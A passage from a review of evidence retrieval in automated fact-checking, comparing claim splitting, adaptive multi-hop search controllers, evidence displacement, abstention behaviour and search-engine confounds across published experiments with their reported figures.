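Other recent systems use a general-purpose language model to write the queries. The program in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) writes a query and summarises what it finds, up to four times per claim. One HoVer claim it has to handle is about a director known for *Miss Potter* and his award nomination for *Babe*. The claim doesn't name the director, Chris Noonan, but a current model might well identify him without searching.

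Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar program with GPT-4.1 Mini in *Simplicity is Enough*. They then had the model analyze the program's failures and rewrite its prompts, which raised the HoVer test score from 47.1% to 54.3% without any change to the model or the collection. These scores aren't comparable with the recall figures above.

The highest recent recall figures are for questions rather than claims. *HyperProve* (2026) reports recall at 10 of 82.3%, 96.2% and 98.2% on three sets of multi-hop questions. On average, 41 points of that recall came after the first hop. These results may not carry over to fact-checking, because questions seldom contain false details, which can mislead a search for evidence on a false claim.

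### What splitting a claim can and can't do

Splitting works well for claims that join independent facts. In the claim about Tarn Head's height and keeper, each half makes a better query than the whole, because results about one fact don't displace results about the other.

The Acme claim is harder to split. One part might be "The founder was born in France", which no longer mentions Acme and could match a page about almost any French founder. Checkers usually fix this by putting the missing name back, but "Mira" isn't in the claim. Writing "the founder of Acme" instead just restores the original claim.

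A checker can plan questions with blanks, such as "Where was [the founder] born?", and fill in the blanks as it finds the answers. Predicting which pages it will need is less reliable. In *HALT* (2026), a language model listed the facts or entities it would need for each multi-hop question before any search. Its lists matched the titles of the right pages with an F1 score (1 is a perfect match) of 0.701 on one dataset and 0.455 on HotpotQA. Some of the mismatches may only be differences in naming.

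Filling in the blanks creates another risk, because a wrong early answer misdirects every later search. Khattab and colleagues point out that a system might confuse Red Flaherty with Robert Flaherty, or pick the right Flaherty but search for the 1958 World Series, which had a different MVP. The later searches could then work perfectly and still return evidence about the wrong player.

Another series might also work. Brooks Robinson, the MVP of the 1970 World Series, is in the Hall of Fame too, so evidence about him supports the claim as well as evidence about Koufax does. But HoVer has only one set of reference evidence per claim, as *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) notes, while FEVER often has several. On HoVer, a checker that used the evidence about Robinson would count as having missed the evidence.

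### Matching evidence to the parts

After splitting a claim, a checker also has to match evidence to each part. Passages that match the claim as a whole may all concern its main topic, leaving one part without evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They had GPT-3.5 split 399 claims from Twitter rumours about five breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences that justified the label. The researchers then left out whole claims that remained unverified and had Qwen3-14B judge whether each of the others was true or false.

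The evidence came from news articles already linked to each claim, so search did not affect the results. F1 is reported here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
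| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

When the sub-claims had correct labels, matching evidence to each one clearly improved on judging the whole claim. Repeating all the evidence for every sub-claim gave a smaller improvement that could be due to chance. But a real checker doesn't have correct labels, which nearly reveal the verdict. Without them, matched evidence did worse than repeated evidence and slightly worse than not splitting the claim. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting needs both matched evidence and reliable labels.

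They also tried labels that Qwen3-14B had itself predicted, and F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These scores varied considerably between runs, and annotators had still chosen the matched evidence, which a working checker would have to choose for itself.

On two other datasets, the researchers had neither labels nor matched evidence. Splitting the claims and repeating the same evidence for each part lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects. F1 also fell on COVID-Fact, from 0.737 to 0.725, but that difference is small enough to be noise. A checker that searches once with the whole claim and then splits it has much the same problem, so it may gain nothing from the split. Searching separately for each part at least shows which part each passage was retrieved for.

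The researchers selected claims by length and number of verbs, which probably favours posts that join several facts over chains like the Acme claim. Matching could be even harder for a chain, because the passage about Alder is useful only when combined with the one about Mira's birthplace.

### How a new passage pushes out an old one

Each time Pavlíček and colleagues' system reselects passages, it scores every candidate against the original claim, so a later search can push a needed passage out of the packet. The later passages in a chain resemble the original claim least, which makes this score a poor test of whether they are needed.

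Suppose the packet holds only three passages and the first search on the Acme claim finds two of the three needed. The checker then searches for "Which country is Alder in?" With invented scores, the packet might change like this:

| Passage | Score against the claim | Before the second search | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | 0.80 | In packet | In packet |
| The founder of Alder's brewery was born in France | 0.75 | Not found | In packet |
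| Acme opened an office in France | 0.60 | In packet | In packet |
| Mira was born in Alder | 0.40 | In packet | Pushed out |
| Alder is a city in France | 0.35 | Not found | Left out |

The second search found the missing fact, but the judge now has only one of the three passages it needs, down from two. The model that ran the searches may have worked out that Mira was born in France, but that doesn't help because the judge in this system normally reads only the claim and the passages in the packet.

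When Pavlíček and colleagues' checker searched full Wikipedia by planning up to three questions and then following up on the unanswered ones, it delivered complete evidence for five claims that a single search had left incomplete. It also lost complete evidence for two claims that the single search had covered. Displacement could explain those two losses, but so could the different queries.

A version that let the model choose its searches lost more. Across all three datasets, it found complete reference evidence for 107 claims but passed it on to the judge for only 89. The model could select the final packet when it declared an investigation finished, but only 119 of its 293 investigations ended that way. The rest hit a step limit or stopped on a repeated action, so the counts don't show how many of the 18 losses were due to the model's own selection mistakes.

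One remedy is to score each passage against the question used to retrieve it, or to reserve a place for the best answer to each question. Another is to keep the passages of a chain together, as Pavlíček and colleagues do in their controller for dependent questions. Baleen saves space by keeping single sentences instead of whole passages, although Khattab and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may lose important context without the rest of its passage.

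## Whether searching again recovers missed evidence

The first search for the Tarn Head claim might return only a tourist brochure, with a line about the lighthouse's automation "in the 1990s". That line casts doubt on the claim but doesn't show when the last keeper left. A person would probably search next for "Tarn Head lighthouse automation last keeper" and find the harbour trust's page. Adaptive search lets a language model try the same thing.

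For a second search to correct a verdict, the first results must contain a clue to what is missing, the model must detect the gap, its next query must find the evidence, and the judge must change its verdict. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, a second search corrects only about 41% of the verdicts that were wrong because of missed evidence. Sometimes the first results contain no clue. If the brochure wrongly gives 1987 as the year the keeper left, nothing prompts the model to keep searching.

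### FIRE's loop: answer or search

The checker in *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives a model the claim and all the evidence collected so far. If the model is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise it writes a search query, and the checker adds the resulting snippets to the evidence and repeats the process. Once the checker reaches a fixed limit on searches, the model must give a verdict. There is no evidence at the start, so a confident model may never search.

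In early trials, the model often wrote nearly the same query again, even when instructed to look for new information. The researchers tested two remedies with GPT-4o-mini on 631 claims. Stopping when two queries or sets of results in a row were almost identical cut the cost of searching from $0.44 to $0.29 with almost no change in accuracy, so about a third of the spending was probably unnecessary. Prompting the model for more varied queries didn't help, but the researchers tested that prompt only in combination with early stopping, which may have ended some searches before the model could write a better query.

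They also tried forcing the model to search, in case it was too confident in its memory.

| Searches required | Search cost | F1, true claims | F1, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| At least one | $0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| At least two | $0.87 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Requiring one search nearly doubled the cost without improving the verdicts. The last row is harder to trust because many claims probably got only one search. Two searches for every claim would have cost about $1.33 at the stated price of about $0.00105 per search.

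Searching could also add little on these claims. When searching wasn't required, the checker averaged about 0.7 searches per claim. On two of three other datasets, GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 on false claims when it couldn't search. The experiments are good evidence that extra searches waste money on easy claims, but we can learn little from them about claims whose evidence the first search missed.

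### Four ways to control the search

Pavlíček and colleagues tested adaptive search on harder material in November 2026, tracking the evidence as well as the verdict. They compared a single search with four controllers, all using the same 9-billion-parameter model:

- A sufficiency gate searches with the claim, then asks the model whether the packet is enough and, if not, which fact is missing. It allows up to two follow-up searches.
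- A question list starts with up to three questions about the claim and follows up once on each one that the packet leaves unanswered.
- A dependency planner is for chains like the Acme claim. It asks "Who founded Acme?", requires a quotation that supports the answer "Mira", and puts that name into the next query.
- A tool agent decides for itself whether to search, read passages, reorder them or finish. It can make up to six searches and twelve decisions per claim.

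The researchers first ran all four on the small collections, where a single search already found nearly everything, so predictably none improved accuracy. The dependency planner did much worse than a single search. It corrected 13 verdicts but made 68 correct ones wrong, and it used eight to ten model calls per claim. Much of the drop in accuracy arose because the planner needs a valid structured reply at every step, and the scoring counted a claim as wrong if any reply failed, even though the judge still gave a verdict. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using complicated procedures with small models than against planning itself.

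The other three controllers also ran on the full collections. The next table covers all 293 claims, except in the evidence columns, which cover only the 128 Wikipedia claims with reference evidence. "Repaired" verdicts were wrong after a single search and right with the controller, and "damaged" verdicts were the reverse.

| Method | Model calls per claim | Complete evidence, FEVER | Complete evidence, FEVER 2.0 | Repaired | Damaged |
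|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.0–1.1 | 54 of 66 | 55 of 62 | – | – |
| Gate | 2.3–2.7 | 54 | 56 | 5 | 5 |
| Question list | 4.6 | 55 | 57 | 18 | 16 |
| Tool agent | 7.7–10.9 | 43 | 42 | 26 | 21 |

The single search left 19 of the 193 Wikipedia claims without complete evidence, so there was missed evidence to recover. The gate makes a second assessment only after a follow-up search. Judging by its call counts, it searched again for roughly 55 of the Wikipedia claims, or somewhat fewer if some calls were retries. The judge's packet changed for only 20 of these, and the evidence became complete for one. Some of the follow-up searches could not have succeeded, because a third of the Wikipedia claims have no evidence that settles them. The model did often report a gap, but the new passages either lacked the evidence or ranked too low against the original claim to enter the packet.

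The question list changed the evidence the judge received for about four in five claims, but it introduced almost as many wrong verdicts as it corrected.

The agent ran the most searches but delivered the least evidence. It found complete evidence for only 48 of the 66 FEVER claims, so most of the shortfall arose during the search, before the agent chose its packet. Its accuracy was still four points higher than the single search's on FEVER and six points higher on AVeriTeC, but it was five points lower on FEVER 2.0.

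Much of the agent's advantage came from claims without a firm verdict. On FEVER, it was right about 12 of the 34 "not enough information" claims, compared with six for the single search. On AVeriTeC, it was right about five of seven, compared with one. An agent that finds less evidence may give the judge less reason to reach a firm verdict, which improves accuracy on these claims without recovering any missed evidence.

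### Identical searches, different verdicts

Even these modest differences may be noise. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections with the same settings. The judge received the same input for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. The repeat corrected 11 verdicts that had been wrong in the first run and got 10 wrong that had been correct. It scored 66.0% on FEVER and 51.6% on FEVER 2.0, the same as the agent.

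The model's replies varied even though its settings should have made them repeatable. The researchers suspect that the server reused stored results from earlier prompts, but they haven't confirmed this. They repeated the comparison with one copy of the model loaded throughout, which removed most of the variation. In the repeat, the gate repaired 7 verdicts and damaged 1, the question list repaired 21 and damaged 19, and the agent repaired 34 and damaged 24.

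The gate's result is the most encouraging of these, but the gate produced six more correct verdicts out of 293 and needed more than twice as many model calls. It corrected seven verdicts and made one wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the gate made no difference. For comparison, moving from the small collections to the full ones had lowered the single search's accuracy by 17 to 29 points.

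A larger test helps to settle the matter for Wikipedia. The researchers also ran the agent on their 714 previously unused claims.

| | Single search | Tool agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, FEVER | 108 of 144 | 81 of 144 |
| Complete evidence, FEVER 2.0 | 201 of 344 | 152 of 344 |
| Accuracy, FEVER | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, FEVER 2.0 | 52.4% | 49.4% |

The agent corrected 75 of the single search's wrong verdicts but made 86 of its correct ones wrong, using almost nine model calls per claim. It was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, so a large benefit from this agent on Wikipedia claims is unlikely.

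The results on AVeriTeC are inconclusive. The agent led by six points in the first run and seven in the second, but both runs used the same 100 claims, and the intervals for both leads include zero. With samples this small, a controller would need a net gain of roughly eight to twelve claims in a hundred to show a clear difference. The researchers also tested the controllers with only one model.

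### Follow-up questions in the AVeriTeC competition

Results from the 2024 AVeriTeC competition look better for adaptive search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that three teams benefited from searching in several rounds, with each round depending on the last. The clearest figures come from the fifth-place system, described in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024). The system generates one question about the claim, searches Google and writes an answer. GPT-4o then receives all the questions and answers so far and either labels the claim true or false, or generates another question.

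Malon used 200 claims to compare writing each question after seeing the earlier answers with writing all the questions in advance. Both versions search several times, so the comparison tests whether seeing earlier answers helps. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and evidence similar enough to the annotators'.

| How the system wrote its questions | Verdict accuracy | AVeriTeC score |
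|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 70.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 72.0% | 38.5% |
| T5 for the first, then GPT-4o one at a time | 75.0% | 49.5% |

Malon attributes the difference between the first and last rows, 4.5 points of accuracy and 15.5 points of AVeriTeC score, to follow-up questions. But the version in the last row also uses a different model to write the first question. When GPT-4o writes every question, the benefit of follow-up questions shrinks to 1.5 points of accuracy (three more correct verdicts out of 200) and 4.5 points of AVeriTeC score.

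The rest of the gain comes from T5, which Malon had trained on the annotators' questions. Their first question was usually a simple rewording of the claim, and T5 learned to imitate that, while GPT-4o tended to write more complicated questions. T5's simpler questions may have led to better searches, but their wording was also closer to the annotators', which directly raises the score.

Another of Malon's tests shows that the score can rise sharply with almost no improvement in verdicts. When the system has fewer than five questions, it rephrases the ones it has and searches again. Without these extra searches, the AVeriTeC score fell from 49.5% to 22.5%, but verdict accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 74.5%, a difference of one claim. The competition's organisers note that the scoring heavily penalises systems that submit too few questions.

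### Three rounds of searching in SAGE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, report a much larger benefit. Their system checks short answers to questions instead of freestanding claims. In each round it searches the web, summarises up to three snippets, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. That note guides the next query. After three rounds, the judge reads the full record.

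GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged them. The researchers measured how well its verdicts agreed with human annotators' using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that take information from two articles to answer.

| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
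| One search | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with a summary and note | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Three rounds also did best with two other search engines. Part of the improvement over a plain search came from the summary and note, which required no further searching. But going from one round to three improved results substantially on AmbigQA, and Pavlíček and colleagues report no improvement close to that size.

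One reason may be that SAGE's first query is unusually weak. The system writes it from the question alone, without the answer it has to check. For "Who was the last keeper at Tarn Head?", the first search would leave out the name in the answer, and only a later query could include it. A fact-checker that searches with the whole claim includes the name in its first query.

Three rounds also give the system up to nine snippets instead of three. Badshah and colleagues didn't test a single search with nine snippets, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better queries and how much from reading more. The gain was 0.06 on HotpotQA, where questions require following a chain of facts, and 0.17 on AmbigQA, which suggests that following such chains wasn't the main benefit.

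More rounds of searching didn't always improve agreement, which dipped slightly after two rounds and fell again at four. The researchers attribute the first drop to occasional off-topic queries. The second came as redundant or irrelevant material accumulated. In 100 cases where the system disagreed with the annotators, the researchers found that 13 of the 199 follow-up queries were off-topic and another 47 were only partly adequate. SAGE's three rounds also took ten model calls and about 26 seconds per answer, compared with one call and three seconds for a plain search.

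### A stronger model that stopped too soon

Usmanova and colleagues tested a loop like FIRE's with Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the others in these experiments. The model read three passages, then either gave a verdict or asked for another search, which returned eight passages.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
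| Second search on request | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The loop produced six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. As with SAGE, the second search gave the model more to read, and the researchers don't say whether it used a new query.

Results were far below those with the reference evidence, which suggests that the model often failed to request a second search when it needed one. It requested one for only 16 of the AVeriTeC claims but gave 33 wrong verdicts, so at least 17 of the errors were on claims where it had accepted the first three passages. Some of these may have been "not enough evidence" verdicts, which would mean that the model identified the evidence as insufficient but returned that as its verdict instead of searching again.

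### When to stop

A checker that stops when its model's confidence is high can repeat this mistake. Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In the small collections, where the evidence was easy to find, 99 of the 193 Wikipedia investigations by Pavlíček and colleagues' agent ended only because it repeated an action. On AVeriTeC, the agent marked all 100 investigations as finished, but 31 still had an open question listed.

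Repetition is therefore still a problem for a small model in 2026, two years after FIRE. In the full collections, 71 of the agent's 293 investigations ended that way and another 103 reached the step limit. Stopping after near-identical queries reduces wasted searches but doesn't find the evidence. Rewording a query can help when the evidence uses different words from the claim, so a strict similarity rule might end a search just before it succeeds.

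Malon's system has a safeguard that takes less computation. Questioning stops once the model is ready to answer "true" or "false", but a separate step then rereads everything and gives the final verdict. Keeping the earlier decision instead lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 70.5%. Removing the additional searches, which used reworded questions, lowered it only to 74.5%, so rereading the existing evidence helped more than searching again.

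### Why the studies disagree

The strength of the first search probably explains much of the disagreement. Pavlíček and colleagues compared their controllers with a hybrid search that gave the judge up to eight passages. The single searches in the other two experiments returned three snippets or three passages, so a second round could add more. A developer with a weak first search might get the same benefit with less computation by improving that search or by reading more results.

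Whether a second search helps also depends on the type of claim. Most FEVER claims need only one article, so the first results seldom reveal a name that the next query needs. HoVer's claims depend on such names, and Baleen's second search helped greatly with those claims. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite Tian and colleagues (2024), who found that a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims.

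Searching again also works only if the evidence is in the collection being searched. Malon's system and SAGE searched the live web, while Pavlíček and colleagues used AVeriTeC's incomplete archive. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that such an archive may not contain the answer to a sensible question if the annotators reached the verdict in a different way.

The systems also differ in which search results they keep. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a later search can displace an earlier finding. SAGE and Malon's system avoid this by passing the results of every round to the judge.

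Model strength is a less certain explanation. Liu and colleagues (2026), whom Pavlíček and colleagues cite, found that small models search less often than larger ones and make more errors in using the search tool. But SAGE achieved its gains with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, while Claude Opus 4.8 often accepted inadequate evidence. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing what is missing.

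## What missing evidence does to the verdict, and why checkers share misses

When the search ends, the judge has to answer with whatever is in the packet. Suppose the packet for the Tarn Head claim holds a tourist brochure and some reviews of The Keeper's Rest, but not the harbour trust's page. The judge may answer "not enough information", which is the right response to that packet even though the claim is false. It may answer from its training, which works only if it recalls the facts about the lighthouse correctly. Or it may mistake a related passage for support, such as a review mentioning that the hotel opened in 1987 in the old keeper's cottage.

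Usmanova and colleagues describe a case in which a misleading passage led a model to reject a true claim. The claim was that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%, but the search returned a snippet about a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%.

Some judges also treat evidence that doesn't mention a fact as evidence against it. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that this happens when a judge has no explicit rule, so its prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 instead of 1850.

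### Do models notice that evidence is missing?

Model judges usually withhold a firm verdict when the evidence they receive is plainly irrelevant. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several judges 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. When the researchers removed the annotators' evidence, the judges gave a firm verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model may have learned the answer in training.

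Missing evidence is harder to recognize when the checker has related passages. Pavlíček and colleagues' study of where errors arise included 65 Wikipedia claims for which "not enough information" was the correct answer. For 39 of them, the small collections held nothing on the subject, and the checker got one wrong. For the other 26, the collections held sentences that annotators had marked for a closely related claim, and the checker got 15 wrong. The search hadn't missed anything, but the judge had relevant passages that didn't settle the claim, as it would after a miss.

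When the checker could search all of Wikipedia, it gave a firm verdict on 48 of the 65. The researchers didn't examine whether any of these verdicts rested on good evidence that the annotators had missed.

*CLADE* (2026) reports a similar effect in question answering. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained on 45% to 84% of questions when the page contained nothing about the answer, but on only 18% to 55% when it gave the answer's broad category. Part of this difference arose because the models guessed more often on the second group of questions even without a page. Partial evidence still reduced abstention by about 14 percentage points after correcting for this, with wrong answers accounting for 7.7 points and correct answers for 6.1.

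In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), six models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when the search returned only negative evidence, but on 16% to 20% when it returned only positive evidence. The questions were grouped by what the search returned, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

Larger models aren't reliably better at this. Joren and colleagues (2025), whom Pavlíček and colleagues cite, found that large models tend to answer when the evidence is insufficient, while small ones abstain or err even when it is sufficient. But on the 300 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence included, a 27-billion-parameter judge classified 156 correctly, while a 9-billion-parameter judge from the same family classified 186 correctly. The larger judge abstained far more often.

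Researchers must also decide when a model should abstain. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counts the evidence as sufficient only if the search returned a summary of the matching fact-check. A model that judges the claim correctly using a different summary is therefore penalized for not abstaining.

### The same model with and without retrieved evidence

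Usmanova and colleagues measured the effect of retrieved evidence by giving two Llama models each claim alone, then with passages found by BM25, using the same prompt both times. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Llama 8B, claim only | Llama 8B, with evidence | Llama 70B, claim only | Llama 70B, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
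| SciFact | 46.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 |
| ClimateCheck | 52.6 | 28.2 | 53.9 | 34.5 |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 | 44.2 |

Evidence raised the smaller model's accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC and lowered it by 24.4 on ClimateCheck. The AVeriTeC gain started from a low base, since without evidence the model was barely better than random guessing, which scored 27.9%. Even with evidence, it was probably less accurate than always answering "refuted" would be, because nearly 60% of the training claims have that label.

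When given evidence on ClimateCheck, the smaller model scored below random guessing's 34.9%. BM25's top 20 results included only 18% of the reference evidence, so most evidence packets probably held abstracts that didn't settle the claim. The researchers conclude that poor evidence misled the models.

Some of the loss may come from abstention, however. In their error analysis, language models overused "not enough information" on informal and scientific claims when the evidence was only loosely related. That answer counts as an error if the annotators had evidence that the model was not given. A model that guesses from the claim alone can therefore score higher than one that correctly labels its evidence insufficient.

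Retrieved passages made Claude Opus 4.8 less accurate on AVeriTeC, the opposite of their effect on the small Llama model. On a sample of 63 claims, Claude judged 51 correctly from the claim alone but only 24 with retrieved passages, which came from TF-IDF instead of BM25. Bad passages can lower a strong model's accuracy more because it does so well without them. Claude may also have seen many of AVeriTeC's published fact-checks in training. The researchers don't report how many of its errors with retrieved passages were abstentions.

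*AfrIFact* (2026) finds that evidence makes a small or inconsistent difference for many models on claims in African languages, and suggests that the models often rely on internal knowledge. But most of these models averaged around 33% accuracy without task-specific training, and a model that can't do the task will also score about the same with and without evidence.

### Clues in the claim's wording

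A judge can also reach the right verdict from a claim's wording. To measure such clues, Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on only the words of the claims and their labels, with no evidence. If most training claims containing "hoax" were false, for example, the classifier would learn to treat that word as a sign of falsehood.

On ClimateCheck, this classifier was right 60.2% of the time. The two AVeriTeC competition systems, which do search for evidence, were right 37.0% and 39.7% of the time. The classifier's F1 was 26.7 points better than random guessing on ClimateCheck, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 6.5 on SciFact.

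Wording clues can therefore hide a miss, because a checker may get full credit for a verdict that its evidence doesn't justify. They wouldn't help with the Tarn Head claim, which reads just as naturally with 1991 in place of 1987.

The classifier shows that the clues exist, but the Llama models may not have used them. The Llama models were not trained on these labels, and their claim-only accuracy could come from knowing some climate science. Walters and colleagues reduce the problem by pairing each outdated claim with a current one that differs only in the fact under test, so the rest of the wording does not indicate which claim is true.

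### How a factuality score hides a miss

Song and colleagues merged VeriScore's "contradicted" and "inconclusive" verdicts into "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare. The merger affects the score of the model that wrote the claims.

If an answer has C claims, of which the checker finds S supported, VeriScore calculates:

precision = S / C

recall = the smaller of S / K and 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

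K is the median number of claims in the models' answers to that type of prompt. Suppose K is 20 and four models each write an answer with 20 claims.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | True claims whose evidence the search missed | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0.75 |
| D | 18 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0.90 |

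Answer B is entirely true, but it gets the same score as C, which has five false claims, and a lower score than D, which has two. Each miss lowers both precision and recall here. A model that writes about obscure places is likely to lose more points than one that writes about famous people, because a search is more likely to miss evidence about obscure places.

The merger is reasonable because an invented detail about a lighthouse seldom has a page contradicting it, so a score that ignored undecided claims would miss many fabrications. But a low score doesn't show whether the model invented something or the search missed it. Song and colleagues themselves say it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. Reporting the undecided claims separately would at least show how much of the score depends on them.

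### Why a second judge is a weak check

Having a second model judge the claim can correct a misreading, but if it works from the same packet as the first, it is no more likely to have the harbour trust's page.

Suppose the search misses the evidence for a share m of claims and a judge always fails without it. When the evidence is there, each judge misreads it with probability e, independently of the other. Then:

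P(both judges fail) = m + (1 − m) × e²

With m = 20% and e = 10%, each judge fails on 28% of claims. If all their failures were independent, both would fail on about 8%. With a shared packet, both fail on 20.8%, and when the first judge fails, the second also fails 74% of the time.

Rereading can improve verdicts when the evidence is present. In their study of larger models and added roles, Pavlíček and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. This raised its correct verdicts from 186 to 196 out of 300. They also tested a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose findings with quotations and another audits them. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the original judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the Tribunal's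 verdicts more independent of the judge.

Different models also often misread things in the same way. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

Running a separate search helps only if it can find different pages. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier checker, reads snippets from Google, as VeriScore does. It searches with two queries written by a model instead of the claim itself, so one checker may find a page that the other misses. But neither can find a page that Google hasn't indexed, and both could miss a sentence that Google leaves out of its snippets. If both report that a claim lacks support, that is weaker evidence against the claim than the same result from two unrelated searches.

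### Ten judges with the same packets

Shared failures also appear in experiments. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families identical packets for 293 claims. The correct answer was "supported" or "refuted" for 215 of them. Depending on the judge, between 17 and 82 of those 215 ended as "not enough information", including some verdicts that the system's validation rules had changed.

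The judges abstained on the same claims far more often than chance would explain. At least seven judges abstained on each of 26 claims, and none abstained on 76 others. If each judge had abstained just as often but on random claims, fewer than one claim would have had seven or more abstentions, and about 16 would have had none.

It doesn't show a shared miss, though, because the researchers didn't check whether these packets held the reference evidence. The judges may have lacked a necessary passage, or they may all have required more explicit proof than the annotators did. In the main experiment, for example, one judge's packet included evidence that a claim came from a satirical website, but the judge abstained because nothing in the packet addressed the event itself.

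Missing evidence probably explains few of the 26. The packets came from small collections of annotated evidence, and in the main experiment, searches of similar collections returned complete evidence for almost every claim.

### Failures that carry over between models

Walters and colleagues tested whether prompts that GPT-5.6 Luna failed with live web search were also harder in their frozen test, where seven model configurations received the same saved results. They compared the odds of failure in the frozen test between prompts Luna had failed and prompts it had passed. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same for both groups.

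The association was clear for seven of nine types of failure, with odds ratios from 1.84 to 6.46. The table shows three of them and a control to check that the method didn't create associations by itself.

| Failure in the frozen test | Luna had failed live | Luna had passed live | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't flag the outdated line in a fact sheet when asked for sources | 16 of 23 | 103 of 394 | 6.46 |
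| Gave an outdated answer | 12 of 93 | 61 of 1,215 | 2.80 |
| Accepted an outdated claim | 155 of 584 | 335 of 2,043 | 1.84 |
| Control: said a named document supported a false claim | 10 of 178 | 39 of 729 | 1.05 |

These failures can't come from searches that missed the page with the correct answer, because the saved results always included it. A model could still have left the page unopened, but the odds ratios don't separate those cases from ones where it opened the page and misread it. The frozen test also included Luna, so some of the carry-over may be Luna repeating its own mistakes.

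To isolate shared misses, researchers would need to run two checkers with separate searches and record what each one's evidence packet contains. They could then compare how often both packets lack the same relevant evidence with the rate expected if the misses were independent.

### Search engines as an uncontrolled factor

Such an experiment would also have to control the search engine. In their paper on FactSearch, Fang and Mackenzie call search infrastructure a "hidden confounding factor". Commercial engines can return different results depending on the date, the location and the version of the service. If a checker's accuracy changes from one month to the next, its developers may not be able to tell whether the judge or the search caused the change.

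FactSearch therefore runs its own copy of SearXNG, open-source software that sends each query to several search engines and combines the results. By default it uses Brave, Qwant, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Startpage. Developers can choose which engines the checker uses, but they can't control what those engines index or how they rank it. Fang and Mackenzie acknowledge that results will still change over time. Different engines may also draw on the same index, so the five searches aren't necessarily independent.

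With GPT-4 as the judge, FactSearch classified 91.1% of claims correctly on FacTool's set of 50 questions and answers, compared with 84.1% for FacTool. Fang and Mackenzie call the search backend the key difference between the two designs. The gap is consistent with broader search finding evidence that Google's snippets missed, particularly since FactSearch recognised about 95% of the true claims and FacTool about 85%.

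But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search engine. Fang and Mackenzie took FacTool's figures from the 2023 paper, so the two systems searched the web about three years apart and may have used different versions of GPT-4. FactSearch also combined five engines while FacTool used one, which could have given the judge more to read.

The systems may not have judged the same claims. FacTool's published percentages fit 233 claims, but no whole number of correct verdicts out of 233 gives FactSearch's 91.07%. A fair test would run both engines on the same day with the same claims, queries and judge, and give the judge the same number of snippets from each.

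## How many checking errors come from retrieval

If a checker gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, its developer can work on the search or on the judge. Usmanova and colleagues recommend the search. They conclude that errors are "caused predominantly by retrieval failures" and that better retrieval would raise accuracy more than a better judge. Their argument has four steps:

1. Judges are much more accurate with the reference evidence than with the evidence a search returns.
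2. The gap exists because the search missed evidence.
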